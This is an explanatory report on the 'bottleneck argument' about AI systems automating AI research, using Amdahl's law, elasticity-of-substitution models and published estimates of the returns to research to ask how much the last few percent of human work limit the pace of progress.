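# The Bottleneck Argument about Self-Improving AI: Why the Last Few Percent of Automation Matter

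## How AI research works and how machines feed back into it

AI research is the work of building better AI systems. It includes finding ideas, writing code, running experiments, preparing data, training models, analyzing the results and deciding what to do next. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and their part in the other work is growing. Because each better AI system can help build the next one, many researchers expect the process to speed up, and some expect it to speed up enormously. The bottleneck argument holds that the pace would depend more on the work people still do than on the work machines have already taken over.

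### One turn of the research cycle

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divide the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, gives a much finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. The tasks include watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

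Suppose a researcher suspects that a company's models would get better at mathematics if worked solutions made up more of their training data. Choosing that question over dozens of others and designing the test both take human time but almost no computing. The researcher has to decide which data mixtures to compare, what result would count as success, and how large a model to train. A small model is cheaper and faster to train, but what works in a small model may fail in a large one.

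The next step is writing the code, which a person once had to do line by line. An AI system can now do most of it, which takes fewer working hours but uses computing power to run the system. Running the experiment then takes computing time to train several small models, perhaps for a day or two, while a person or program watches for failures and restarts what breaks.

Interpreting the results takes human attention again. Someone has to work out whether the extra solutions helped or some of the test problems slipped into the training data, and whether a gain of one percentage point is real. Finally, someone decides whether to use the new mixture in the next big training run. That decision may take a single meeting, but a mistake is serious because a big run can last three months or more.

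Favaro and Clark observe that the "doing" in this cycle now takes almost no human time, though it still uses compute. For now, people still choose which problems matter, judge which results to trust and recognize dead ends. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described much the same division of work in its November 2026 *Technical primer*. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

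Handing a task to AI can also create more work for people at other stages. At Anthropic, once AI systems were producing far more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

### Three uses of computing power

An AI company's research uses computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Experimental compute is used to test ideas, as with the small models in the example. Training compute goes into the final run that produces the model the company will release. Inference compute runs finished models, which in research are the AI workers that write the code and carry out the experiments.

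Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent only about 10 percent of its 2024 research compute on final training runs. The rest went to experiments, including training that never fed directly into a public product. They found no public data on spending for the AI workers' portion, but they quote a July 2026 OpenAI announcement that the share of research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, but its present level can't be determined from the growth figure alone.

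All three uses compete for the same chips. A company that doubles the number of AI systems it uses as researchers has less computing power left for their experiments. This hardly matters while people are the scarce input, but it could matter a great deal afterwards.

### The feedback loop

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord spells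 out that this process repeats, which Good left implicit. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at other intellectual work.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already outperforms people at everything. It skips the stage AI companies are in now, in which machines do part of the research and people do the rest. Elsewhere in the essay, Good does describe how abilities were divided at the time, crediting machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, points out that many later writers also went straight to the dramatic case in which AI development rapidly becomes fully automatic.

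Chan and colleagues describe a version of the loop that can start earlier. Better AI systems do more research tasks and do them faster, which amounts to a larger research workforce. That workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems reached the level of expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

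AI systems can get better through software or chips, and the software feedback loop is much faster. Software here means data, algorithms, code and the organization of the research. A company can use an improved system for research almost as soon as it exists. Getting more and better chips usually requires manufacturing and construction, which take years.

Better software can also substitute for more chips. If a model needs half as much computing power to run, the company can run twice as many copies on the hardware it already has. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

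This is why much of the debate concerns a "software intelligence explosion" (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*), a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In another feedback loop, better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

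Even the software loop takes time to complete. Ord calls the time for one pass the generation time. A company that trains every new system from scratch cannot make this much shorter than a training run, but it can save time by training an existing model further.

### Why ideas get harder to find

A feedback loop need not accelerate. Researchers tend to pick the easy and promising ideas first, so each improvement usually takes more work than the last. Economists call this the fishing-out effect. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has required substantially more research labor over time.

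Some kinds of improvement also have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If the kernels already run at 50 percent efficiency, further work can at most double their efficiency.

Adding researchers also brings losses, because two teams may chase the same idea, or one may have to wait for another's result. This stepping-on-toes effect applies to AI researchers too, so a million of them would probably produce much less than a million times the output of one. The commentator Linch adds that AI assistance does not by itself give a company more chips, so every extra experiment draws on the same limited supply. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI has to speed up the research work by far more than double to double the overall pace of progress.

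So the workforce grows while the ideas get harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose AI does all the research and nothing else is in short supply. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of the total research effort so far more than doubles software efficiency, and slows down if it less than doubles it. The number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of effort is usually called the returns to research, or r, and its value is disputed. Good's "unquestionably" was too strong in any case, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, machines that can design better machines may still fail to produce an explosion if returns diminish or some other input limits progress.

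### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The usual name for the whole process is "recursive self-improvement", but authors mean at least three different things by it. In June 2026, Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, collected the competing terms from publications from Good onward. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) finds that most of the terms were coined once and never taken up again. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that caught on.

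In the loosest usage, any feedback counts. Ord uses the phrase "very inclusively", to cover cases in which people still do almost all the work, cases in which AI does all of it, and even gains that quickly fade. The drawback is that nearly every technology then qualifies. For instance, better computer chips power the tools engineers use to design better chips.

A narrower usage requires the feedback to build on itself. Clark, also a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a "prosaic" version in which AI companies see a compounding speedup in productivity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly requires that improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, which a growing role for AI in research is not enough to show. People, AI agents and automatic tests can form the loop together, so this usage doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code.

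The strictest usage requires full autonomy, meaning that an AI system can design its own successor without people. Clark calls this the "maximalist" version. *When AI builds itself*, which Clark and Favaro published the same month, and AISI's primer also use the term in this sense.

Some apparent disagreements about the facts are about what these words mean. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." In November Linch wrote that it was already in its "early-to-middle stages". Linch's evidence was that AI had sped up AI research, and Anthropic had also reported a speed-up.

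Researchers also define "intelligence explosion" differently. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as a process that results in exponential growth in AI capabilities. Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and Cunningham and colleagues as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A researcher could expect an intelligence explosion under the first definition and think it impossible under the last.

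In this report, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next ones. This definition doesn't require full automation, because the bottleneck argument is largely about the period when people still do some of the work. It also leaves open whether the process accelerates and how much of it runs without people.

### The bottleneck argument and four views of it

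The bottleneck argument is about the human share of AI research, which is the fraction of the work that still needs people, measured by how long the work would take if people did all of it. AI research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so however fast the machines are, progress has to wait for the tasks that people still do. Once fast machines do nearly everything, the pace depends mainly on how small the human share is. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation can then double the speed of research, because it halves that share. At 100 percent, people no longer limit the pace, and any remaining limit must come from something else.

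People who accept this reasoning still disagree about what it implies. Some conclude that full automation is the turning point, because only then can the loop run without waiting for people. Others expect the remaining human tasks to keep progress slow, perhaps for a long time, since the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. A third group thinks that if the human share of the work shrinks quickly, progress could accelerate dramatically even before it reaches zero. A fourth expects other limits to hold back progress once people no longer do, such as a shortage of compute for experiments or the months a training run takes.

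## The arithmetic of the last few percent

The idea that one more percent of automation can double the speed of research comes from a rule in computer design. In the 1960s, engineers disagreed about whether to keep improving single processors or to connect many of them to work on one program. Gene Amdahl of IBM defended the single processor in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). Some of a program's instructions have to run one after another, and extra processors don't speed those up. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl put them at about 40 percent of the instructions in real programs of the time. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that parallel computing could make programs at most five to seven times faster.

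### Steps done in sequence

A research project also has parts that AI can speed up and parts that it can't. Suppose a project would take people 100 hours, and AI can do 99 of those hours of work 100 times faster. The AI's share then takes just under one hour, and the remaining human work still takes one. The whole project takes about two hours, so it runs only about 50 times faster.

To put this generally, let a be the automated share of the work and k the machine speed, meaning how many times faster than people AI does its part. If the project used to take one unit of time, AI's part now takes a/k and the people's part still takes 1 − a. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new:

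S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

This is Amdahl's law. For the last two percent of automation it gives these speed-ups:

| Machine speed (k) | 98 percent automated | 99 percent automated | 100 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 34 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 91 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 100 | No limit |

The last few percent of automation matter most when AI is already much faster than humans. If AI works at 10 times human speed, going from 98 percent to full automation makes research less than a fifth faster. At 1,000 times human speed, the same step makes research 21 times faster.

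The difference comes from how much of the elapsed time people account for. At 99 percent automation and a machine speed of 10, their share is about 9 percent, so removing them saves little. At a machine speed of 100 it is half, and at 1,000 it is 91 percent. As a rough rule, people account for most of the elapsed time once the machine speed exceeds one divided by the fraction of the work they do, which is about 50 when they do 2 percent of the work and about 100 when they do 1 percent.

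Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, describes Amdahl's law as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts, an average in which the slow parts count most. If two equally weighted parts both run at speed 1 and one becomes infinitely fast, their harmonic mean rises only to 2.

With unlimited machine speed, the term a/k disappears and the speed-up is one divided by the human share. Saylor Academy gives the example of a computer program that is 95 percent parallelizable, which can never run more than 20 times faster, however many processors it has.

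Each halving of the human share of the work doubles this limit on the speedup. Going from no automation to 50 percent is one halving, and so is going from 98 to 99 percent. The first step automates half of all the work and the second only one hundredth of it, yet with unlimited machine speed both double the pace of research. Two more halvings bring automation to 99.5 and then 99.75 percent, with limits of 200 and 400, but no number of halvings reaches full automation.

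When automation is nearly complete, a small error in measuring the automated share can greatly change the estimated limit on speed-up. Suppose a company estimates that it has automated 98 percent of its research but could be off by one percentage point either way. The limit could then be anywhere from 33 to 100 times. At 50 percent automation, the same error would put the limit between 1.96 and 2.04 times.

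The formula also gives the largest share of the work that people can do at a given speed-up. *AI 2027*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, includes a speed-up in AI research of 25 times once AI can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher, 250 times once AI is vastly better than that researcher, and 2,000 times once AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. If these speed-ups had to come from doing the same work faster, people could do at most 4 percent, 0.4 percent and 0.05 percent of it. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, those shares are two weeks, one day and one hour of work.

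The forum post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* makes this objection, arguing that speed-ups above 1,000 times require AI to accelerate nearly every activity in research. Its writer later accepted that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the AI 2027 forecast's milestones, which already assume AI that is better than people at almost everything. Even so, the arithmetic shows that speed-ups this large leave little room for human work.

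Karnofsky had argued earlier that AI could dramatically accelerate science and technology. *Weak point in "most important century"* names the gap between automating almost all of that work and automating all of it as the argument's weakest point. AI might automate only 99 percent of what science needs. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but be unable to get regulatory clearance. The last 1 percent could then hold back everything else. Karnofsky grants that only a small and limited set of tasks could stay with people without slowing progress a lot.

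### When people move to the work that remains

Amdahl's law describes a single project in which each step waits for the one before. If 99 percent of the work is automated and the machines work 100 times as fast as people, the people on that project are idle about half the time. A company would have them start on another project while the machines worked, and would move those whose old tasks AI had taken over to tasks that still needed people.

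Tadepalli (2026), of the research organization GovAI, models research in this way in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The model starts with a fixed amount of human labor, L, and an amount of AI labor, X. Both are measured in researcher-equivalents, so if X is 100 times L, the AI systems can do 100 times as much work as the people on the tasks that AI can do. Whether this work comes from a few fast systems or many slow ones doesn't matter. The model includes the computing power that runs AI workers but not the computing power for experiments, so the limits it describes come from labor alone.

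The result depends on how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, a company that wants the most research for its money will raise the ratio of the cheaper task to the other by σ percent.

Suppose people choose which ideas to test and AI does the testing. If σ is 0, every test needs a fixed amount of human thought, so extra AI labor is useless once AI has tested every idea people have chosen. If σ is higher, the company can get by with less human thought per test, because AI can test more of the options people would otherwise have to rule out. Tadepalli assumes that σ is below 1, so extra AI labor helps but can never fully replace the missing human work.

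The company puts its people on the human tasks and its AI systems on the automated ones, and spreads each group evenly. The automated tasks then have m = X/a units of labor each, and the human tasks have h = L/(1 − a). Total research output is

R = [a · m^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) · h^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

At σ = 0.5 this simplifies to

R = 1 / (a/m + (1 − a)/h)

which is Amdahl's formula again, with labor per task in place of speed. But people no longer work at a fixed speed of 1. If they do only 1 percent of the work and all of them concentrate on it, each remaining task has 100 times as much human labor as before.

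Now let AI labor grow without limit. Because σ is below 1, the exponent on m is negative, so the first term shrinks to nothing and only the human term is left. Putting in L/(1 − a) for h gives the most research that the company can do at a given level of automation:

Ceiling = L(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Two effects raise this ceiling as the human share shrinks. People concentrate on fewer tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − a). The abundant results of the automated tasks also partly make up for the scarce human work, which at σ = 0.5 multiplies output by 1/(1 − a) again. At σ = 0 the second effect is absent, and the ceiling equals Amdahl's limit of 50 times human output at 98 percent automation and 100 times at 99 percent. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2,500 times human output at 98 percent and 10,000 times at 99 percent.

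Halving the human share therefore doubles the ceiling at σ = 0, quadruples it at σ = 0.5 and raises it about 5.9 times at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value. As σ approaches 1, the ceiling rises without limit.

A company with plenty of automation may still have too little AI labor to reach this ceiling. Tadepalli's second cap is the total amount of labor, L + X. Output equals L + X when all the labor is spread evenly over all the tasks, and any unevenness lowers it. Research output cannot exceed the smaller of the two caps.

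The table shows research output as a multiple of what the people could do alone.

| AI labor (times human labor) | σ | 98 percent automated | 99 percent automated | 100 percent automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 101 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 735 | 926 | 1,001 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 10,001 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2,016 | 5,050 | 10,001 |
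| 10,000 | 0.61 | 4,990 | 7,780 | 10,001 |

At σ = 0, human labor limits output until automation is almost complete. At 98 or 99 percent automation, raising AI labor from 100 to 10,000 times human labor adds nothing, because 100 times is already enough to do the automated tasks as fast as people do the rest. With 10,000 times as much AI labor as human labor, automating the last percent multiplies output by 100.

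At σ = 0.5, output rises much more smoothly. With AI labor still at 10,000 times human labor, going from 98 to 99 percent multiplies output by 2.5, and the last percent only doubles it. If AI labor is just 100 times human labor, the last two percent add almost nothing, because AI labor is then scarce and automating another task spreads it more thinly. Past about 99 percent, people add more to output if they also help with tasks that AI can do.

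So the human share stops mattering roughly where the two caps meet, which depends on both σ and the amount of AI labor. With 10,000 times as much AI labor as human labor, the caps meet at a human share of about 0.01 percent if σ is 0, about 1 percent if σ is 0.5 and nearly 3 percent if σ is 0.61. More AI labor moves that point closer to full automation. With a million times as much AI labor as human labor and σ still at 0.5, the caps meet at about 0.1 percent.

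Chan and colleagues estimated how many AI researchers one leading developer's chips could support, and their estimate suggests a ratio of roughly 1,000 or more. At a ratio of 1,000, the last two percent of automation raise output by about a third if σ is 0.5 and twentyfold if σ is 0.

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, derives a ceiling with the same exponent but starts from a research budget that pays for both people and machines. In his main example, σ is 0.5, and machines already do half of the research tasks and account for a third of the spending. If AI took over 90 percent of the remaining human tasks and became infinitely productive, progress could be at most 225 times faster. The limit would fall to four times if AI took over only a quarter of those tasks.

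A more modest, tenfold speed-up needs much less automation. In the same example, AI would have to take over about half of the current human tasks, with practically infinite productivity. If it takes over 60 percent, a hundredfold gain in productivity is enough, and at 80 percent, a tenfold gain is enough. Large speed-ups require AI to be both productive and able to do a wide range of tasks, but once it can do more than half of them, automating slightly more greatly reduces the productivity it needs.

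### How large σ is

The evidence on σ is indirect. Tadepalli's baseline of 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's model of AI automation, and comparable models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in the economy as a whole. Direct estimates of how easily computing power replaces labor in AI research vary so widely that Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83.

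Jones relies on his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In every field, the weaker inputs to research held back the result, and the median σ was about 0.5. But the study measured how output changed with the people on a team, not how well machines can substitute for people, which is the question here.

Jones also suggests simply checking whether progress takes off when an important research task becomes vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for one big regression by hand would take Jones a lifetime, and a computer does it in a minute. Economists run regressions all the time, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence that σ is below 1 in economics, and Jones gives similar examples from other fields. But this evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.6, and the difference between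 such values matters enormously.

At 99 percent automation, the ceiling is 100 times human output if σ is 0, about 134,000 times if σ is 0.61, and hundreds of billions of times if σ is 0.83. At 0.83, the ceiling would not matter in practice, because no company would have enough AI labor to reach it.

Both models also treat σ as constant, which is a problem because the estimates come from settings in which people do much of the work, while the ceiling is calculated for a laboratory where they do only 1% of it. If the last human tasks are harder to work around than the earlier ones, because they consist of decisions that everything else depends on, σ would fall as automation advanced and the final steps would look more like the σ = 0 rows of the table. If AI systems get better at working around missing human input, σ would rise.

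### What the percentage measures

The calculations work only because they measure the human share in working time. In a project with ten tasks, nine might take a person one hour each and the tenth 91 hours. If AI takes over the nine short tasks, it has automated 90 percent of the tasks but only 9 percent of the work, and even with infinitely fast machines the project runs 1.1 times faster. If AI takes over only the long task, it has automated 10 percent of the tasks, and the project can run 11 times faster.

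For this reason Tadepalli counts a ten-hour task as ten times as much work as a one-hour task. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's work on its models into 378 categories and likewise weighted each by the staff time it takes.

Benchmarks are less suitable for estimating the automated share. Jones suggests using PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine learning papers. The test divides this work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and the best AI system at the time could do 21 percent of them. That figure matches the automated share only if the tasks AI could do were, on average, about as long as the ones it couldn't. The test also leaves out the work of deciding what to research, since the papers already exist.

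Once AI has taken over 98 percent of the staff's old work, they spend all their hours on the other 2 percent. A survey of their working day would then show almost no automation, so how staff spend their time now can't be used to estimate the human share of the old work.

Checking what AI produces counts as human work too. Suppose AI does every task in a project, but people need three minutes to review work that would have taken them an hour. The human share is then 5 percent, so the speed-up can't exceed a factor of 20, even though a list of the project's tasks would show AI doing all of them.

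The set of tasks also changes. In a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall points to particle physics, where computers radically improved some key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New tools can create new tasks for people. If that happens in AI research, the human share could stop shrinking for a while, or even grow, as the machines improve.

### From faster research to faster progress

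AI progress may speed up by less than research output does. In Tadepalli's model, the rate of progress is proportional to research output raised to a power λ, which is more than 0 and at most 1. If λ is 1, doubling research output doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling research output makes progress only about 1.4 times faster, and multiplying it by 100 makes progress 10 times faster.

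With 10,000 times as much AI labor as human labor and σ at 0, research output is 50, 100 and 10,001 times the human level at 98, 99 and 100 percent automation. If λ were 0.5, the rate of progress would be about 7, 10 and 100 times the human level. The last percent would still matter more than the one before it, but it would bring a tenfold gain in progress instead of a hundredfold one. Going from 98 to 99 percent would still double research output, but the progress that users of AI could notice would be only about 40 percent faster.

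The main reason for a λ below 1 is the stepping-on-toes effect. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. Doubling everything in a factory can at least double its output, but a second copy of an idea is nearly worthless.

Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, thinks even a constant λ is too optimistic an assumption when the number of researchers explodes. With a constant λ, a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a team trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team with today's tools, they won't succeed in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, then implement and test them, probably over several rounds, and each round has to wait for the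 one before.

AI research has similar limits. Some computations in a training run depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run much shorter. AIs doing research also have to coordinate their work, though this should be easier for them than for people, since they can start as identical copies and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once, but the number would still be finite.

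How quickly the returns diminish is an open empirical question. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates two effects that are easy to confuse: the losses from working in parallel and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

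If research output jumps to a higher level and stays there, progress speeds up at once and then slows again as new ideas get harder to find. Jones makes the same point about measures that normally grow exponentially, such as the number of transistors on a chip. A burst of AI capability would probably bring larger gains in these measures at first than later on. A laboratory that reached 99 percent automation and stayed there would therefore get only a temporary boost. For progress to keep accelerating in Tadepalli's model, the human share has to keep shrinking and AI labor has to keep growing, both fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas.

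## The case that full automation is the turning point

On this view, progress can keep accelerating after a laboratory has automated all of its research, even though nothing is left to automate. Human labor no longer limits research output, which can raise the pace at once. The feedback loop also changes, because every improvement in software now enlarges the whole research workforce instead of only the automated part, which was already plentiful.

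To see the change in the loop, suppose that σ is 0.5 and that better software lets a company run twice as many AI workers on the same chips, then twice as many again. Tadepalli's formula gives these amounts of research, as multiples of what the people could do alone:

| AI labor (times human labor) | 99 percent automated | 100 percent automated |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,050 | 10,001 |
| 20,000 | 6,711 | 20,001 |
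| 40,000 | 8,032 | 40,001 |
| 80,000 | 8,909 | 80,001 |

At 99 percent automation, the first doubling of AI labor adds a third to research output, the next adds a fifth and the one after that a ninth. Output stays below 10,000 however many AI workers the company adds. The loop would run down even if good ideas didn't get harder to find. At 100 percent, each doubling of AI labor doubles output, so only the growing difficulty of finding ideas or a shortage of something other than labor can slow the loop.

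At 99.9 percent automation, the ceiling is a million times human output, so the self-improvement loop could run much longer. In this model, though, the loop eventually stops if humans still do any share of the work.

### Explosive growth in an economic model

Economists worked out a general version of this argument before AI did much research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models an economy whose stock of ideas, A, grows through research. Machines do some research tasks and people do the rest, and σ is below 1. Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists, later developed the model of research described above.

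Once machines are plentiful, the number of people limits the pace of research. With a fixed number of people and a fixed level of automation, new ideas arrive at a rate proportional to A^φ, where A is the stock of ideas already found. The exponent φ is positive if existing ideas help researchers find more and negative if the easy ideas are running out.

When machines do all the research, the workforce no longer stays fixed. More ideas make the economy richer, and a richer economy can afford more machines to do research. In the simplest form of the model, the research workforce grows in line with A itself, so the rate of new ideas becomes A times A^φ:

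dA/dt = A^(1 + φ)

Full automation has added 1 to the exponent. If φ is above 0, the growth rate keeps rising and A reaches infinity in a finite time. With φ at 0.5 and initial growth of 10 percent a year, that takes 20 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must leave something out, but the model contains nothing that slows the acceleration.

Partial automation has much milder effects. A one-time increase in the automated share gives the economy more ideas but, if φ is below 1, doesn't change its long-run growth rate. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth settles at a higher rate. For example, with σ and φ both at 0.5 and AI taking over a tenth of the remaining tasks each year, the stock of ideas ends up growing at a steady rate of about 40 percent a year, which is extraordinarily fast but not explosive.

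This contrast depends on σ. When σ is exactly 1, Aghion and colleagues find that growth can explode with only half of production tasks and half of research tasks automated, provided new ideas raise production enough. (Trammell found a mistake in their proof and supplied a correct one.) When σ is above 1, growth can explode with no automation at all, because the economy can replace researchers by accumulating machines. Aghion and colleagues take this as a reason to treat σ below 1 as the natural case.

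Even full automation isn't enough in their model if φ is 0 or less. They compare research to fishing, where AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but doesn't change what is in the pond. They see one way AI might help with the difficulty of finding new ideas. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and an AI that can take in far more of what is already known may not face that burden.

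### Waiting for people

The formulas so far count only the hours that people work, but people also add delays when machines have to wait for them. In the earlier example of 100 hours of work, AI did its part in about an hour and a person did the last hour, so the cycle took about two hours, assuming the person could start immediately. If the machines finish in the evening and the person starts eight hours later, the cycle takes about ten hours, compared with about one if no person is involved.

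Suppose the machines' work and the person's work each take an hour per cycle. Automating the person's part, the last percent of the work, doubles the pace if the person is always available and makes it ten times faster if the machines must wait eight hours for them. If the person's hour is split into four decisions, each with an eight-hour wait, the cycle takes about 34 hours. Faster machines barely help. At 1,000 times human speed, their part takes six minutes, but the ten-hour cycle still takes about nine hours.

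A company could shorten the wait without full automation by adding night shifts. It could also use the machines for other projects in the meantime, but that wouldn't bring the next round of this project any closer, which matters when each round builds on the results of the last. The argument from waiting is weaker for decisions about the biggest training runs, because eight hours is very little compared with a three-month run.

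### Estimates of the returns to research

Once AI does all the research, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the system's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, efficiency then becomes infinite after eight months.

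Progress neither fades nor accelerates when the requirement exactly doubles each time, which corresponds to returns to research, r, of 1. In the fading example r is about 0.6, and in the accelerating one it is about 1.7. The condition in the economic model is closely related. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, r equals 1/(1 − φ), so r above 1 means the same as φ above 0.

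Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research by measuring how many times software efficiency has doubled with each doubling of total human research effort. Eth and Davidson start with image recognition, where Epoch AI's central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust upward because these figures leave out both improvements made after the main training and new abilities that don't show up as efficiency. They adjust downward because they assume a fixed stock of chips, whereas past researchers had more computing power for experiments every year.

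Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also assume a fixed stock of chips. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates, at least at first, after full automation. To estimate the initial jump in speed, they assume AI can replace every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times faster. This multiplies research labor by 900, but in their median estimate software progress becomes only eight times faster, with a range from 2 to 32.

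Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their highest central estimate of r is for language models, the only one of the three fields whose whole 90 percent range is above 1. They then try another method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff, its computing power and the efficiency of language models, and the growth rates they give imply an r just below 1.

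| Source | Basis | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software, chips still growing | – | 1 to 4 |
| Eth and Davidson | The same, chips fixed | – | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Chips fixed | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Papers in three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing power | about 0.96 | – |

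These estimates are less independent than they look, because Eth and Davidson, like Davidson and Houlden, rely heavily on the same earlier work by Epoch AI, and Ho and Whitfill's count of papers follows the same approach. The count also misses ideas from neighboring fields. For instance, language models use a design feature that computer vision researchers inspired. If research in those fields grew more slowly, the true r would be higher.

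Growth in computing power, however, biases the estimates upward, because some of the progress credited to researchers may come from having more chips. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experimental compute stays fixed and accounts for two thirds of the contribution to research, all their estimates fall by a factor of three, to below 1.

### How a value of r becomes a pace

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's central values would mean if nothing else held research back. They describe the growth of software quality, S, with the equation

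dS/dt = S^(1 − β) · E^λ

where E is the research workforce, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel, and β measures how much harder ideas get to find as software improves. With research fully automated, E grows in proportion to S, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ − β). It rises if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that r, defined as λ/β, is above 1.

Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Chan and colleagues start from the present, when better software doubles training efficiency in about 4.5 months. Nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

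The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers. But its λ of 1.40 is generous, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research, whereas the stepping-on-toes effect implies that it less than doubles it. If r stays the same, reaching a tenfold pace takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5. With a smaller r of 1.1 and β at 1.01, it takes about five years and requires a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency. With r at 1 or below, it never happens.

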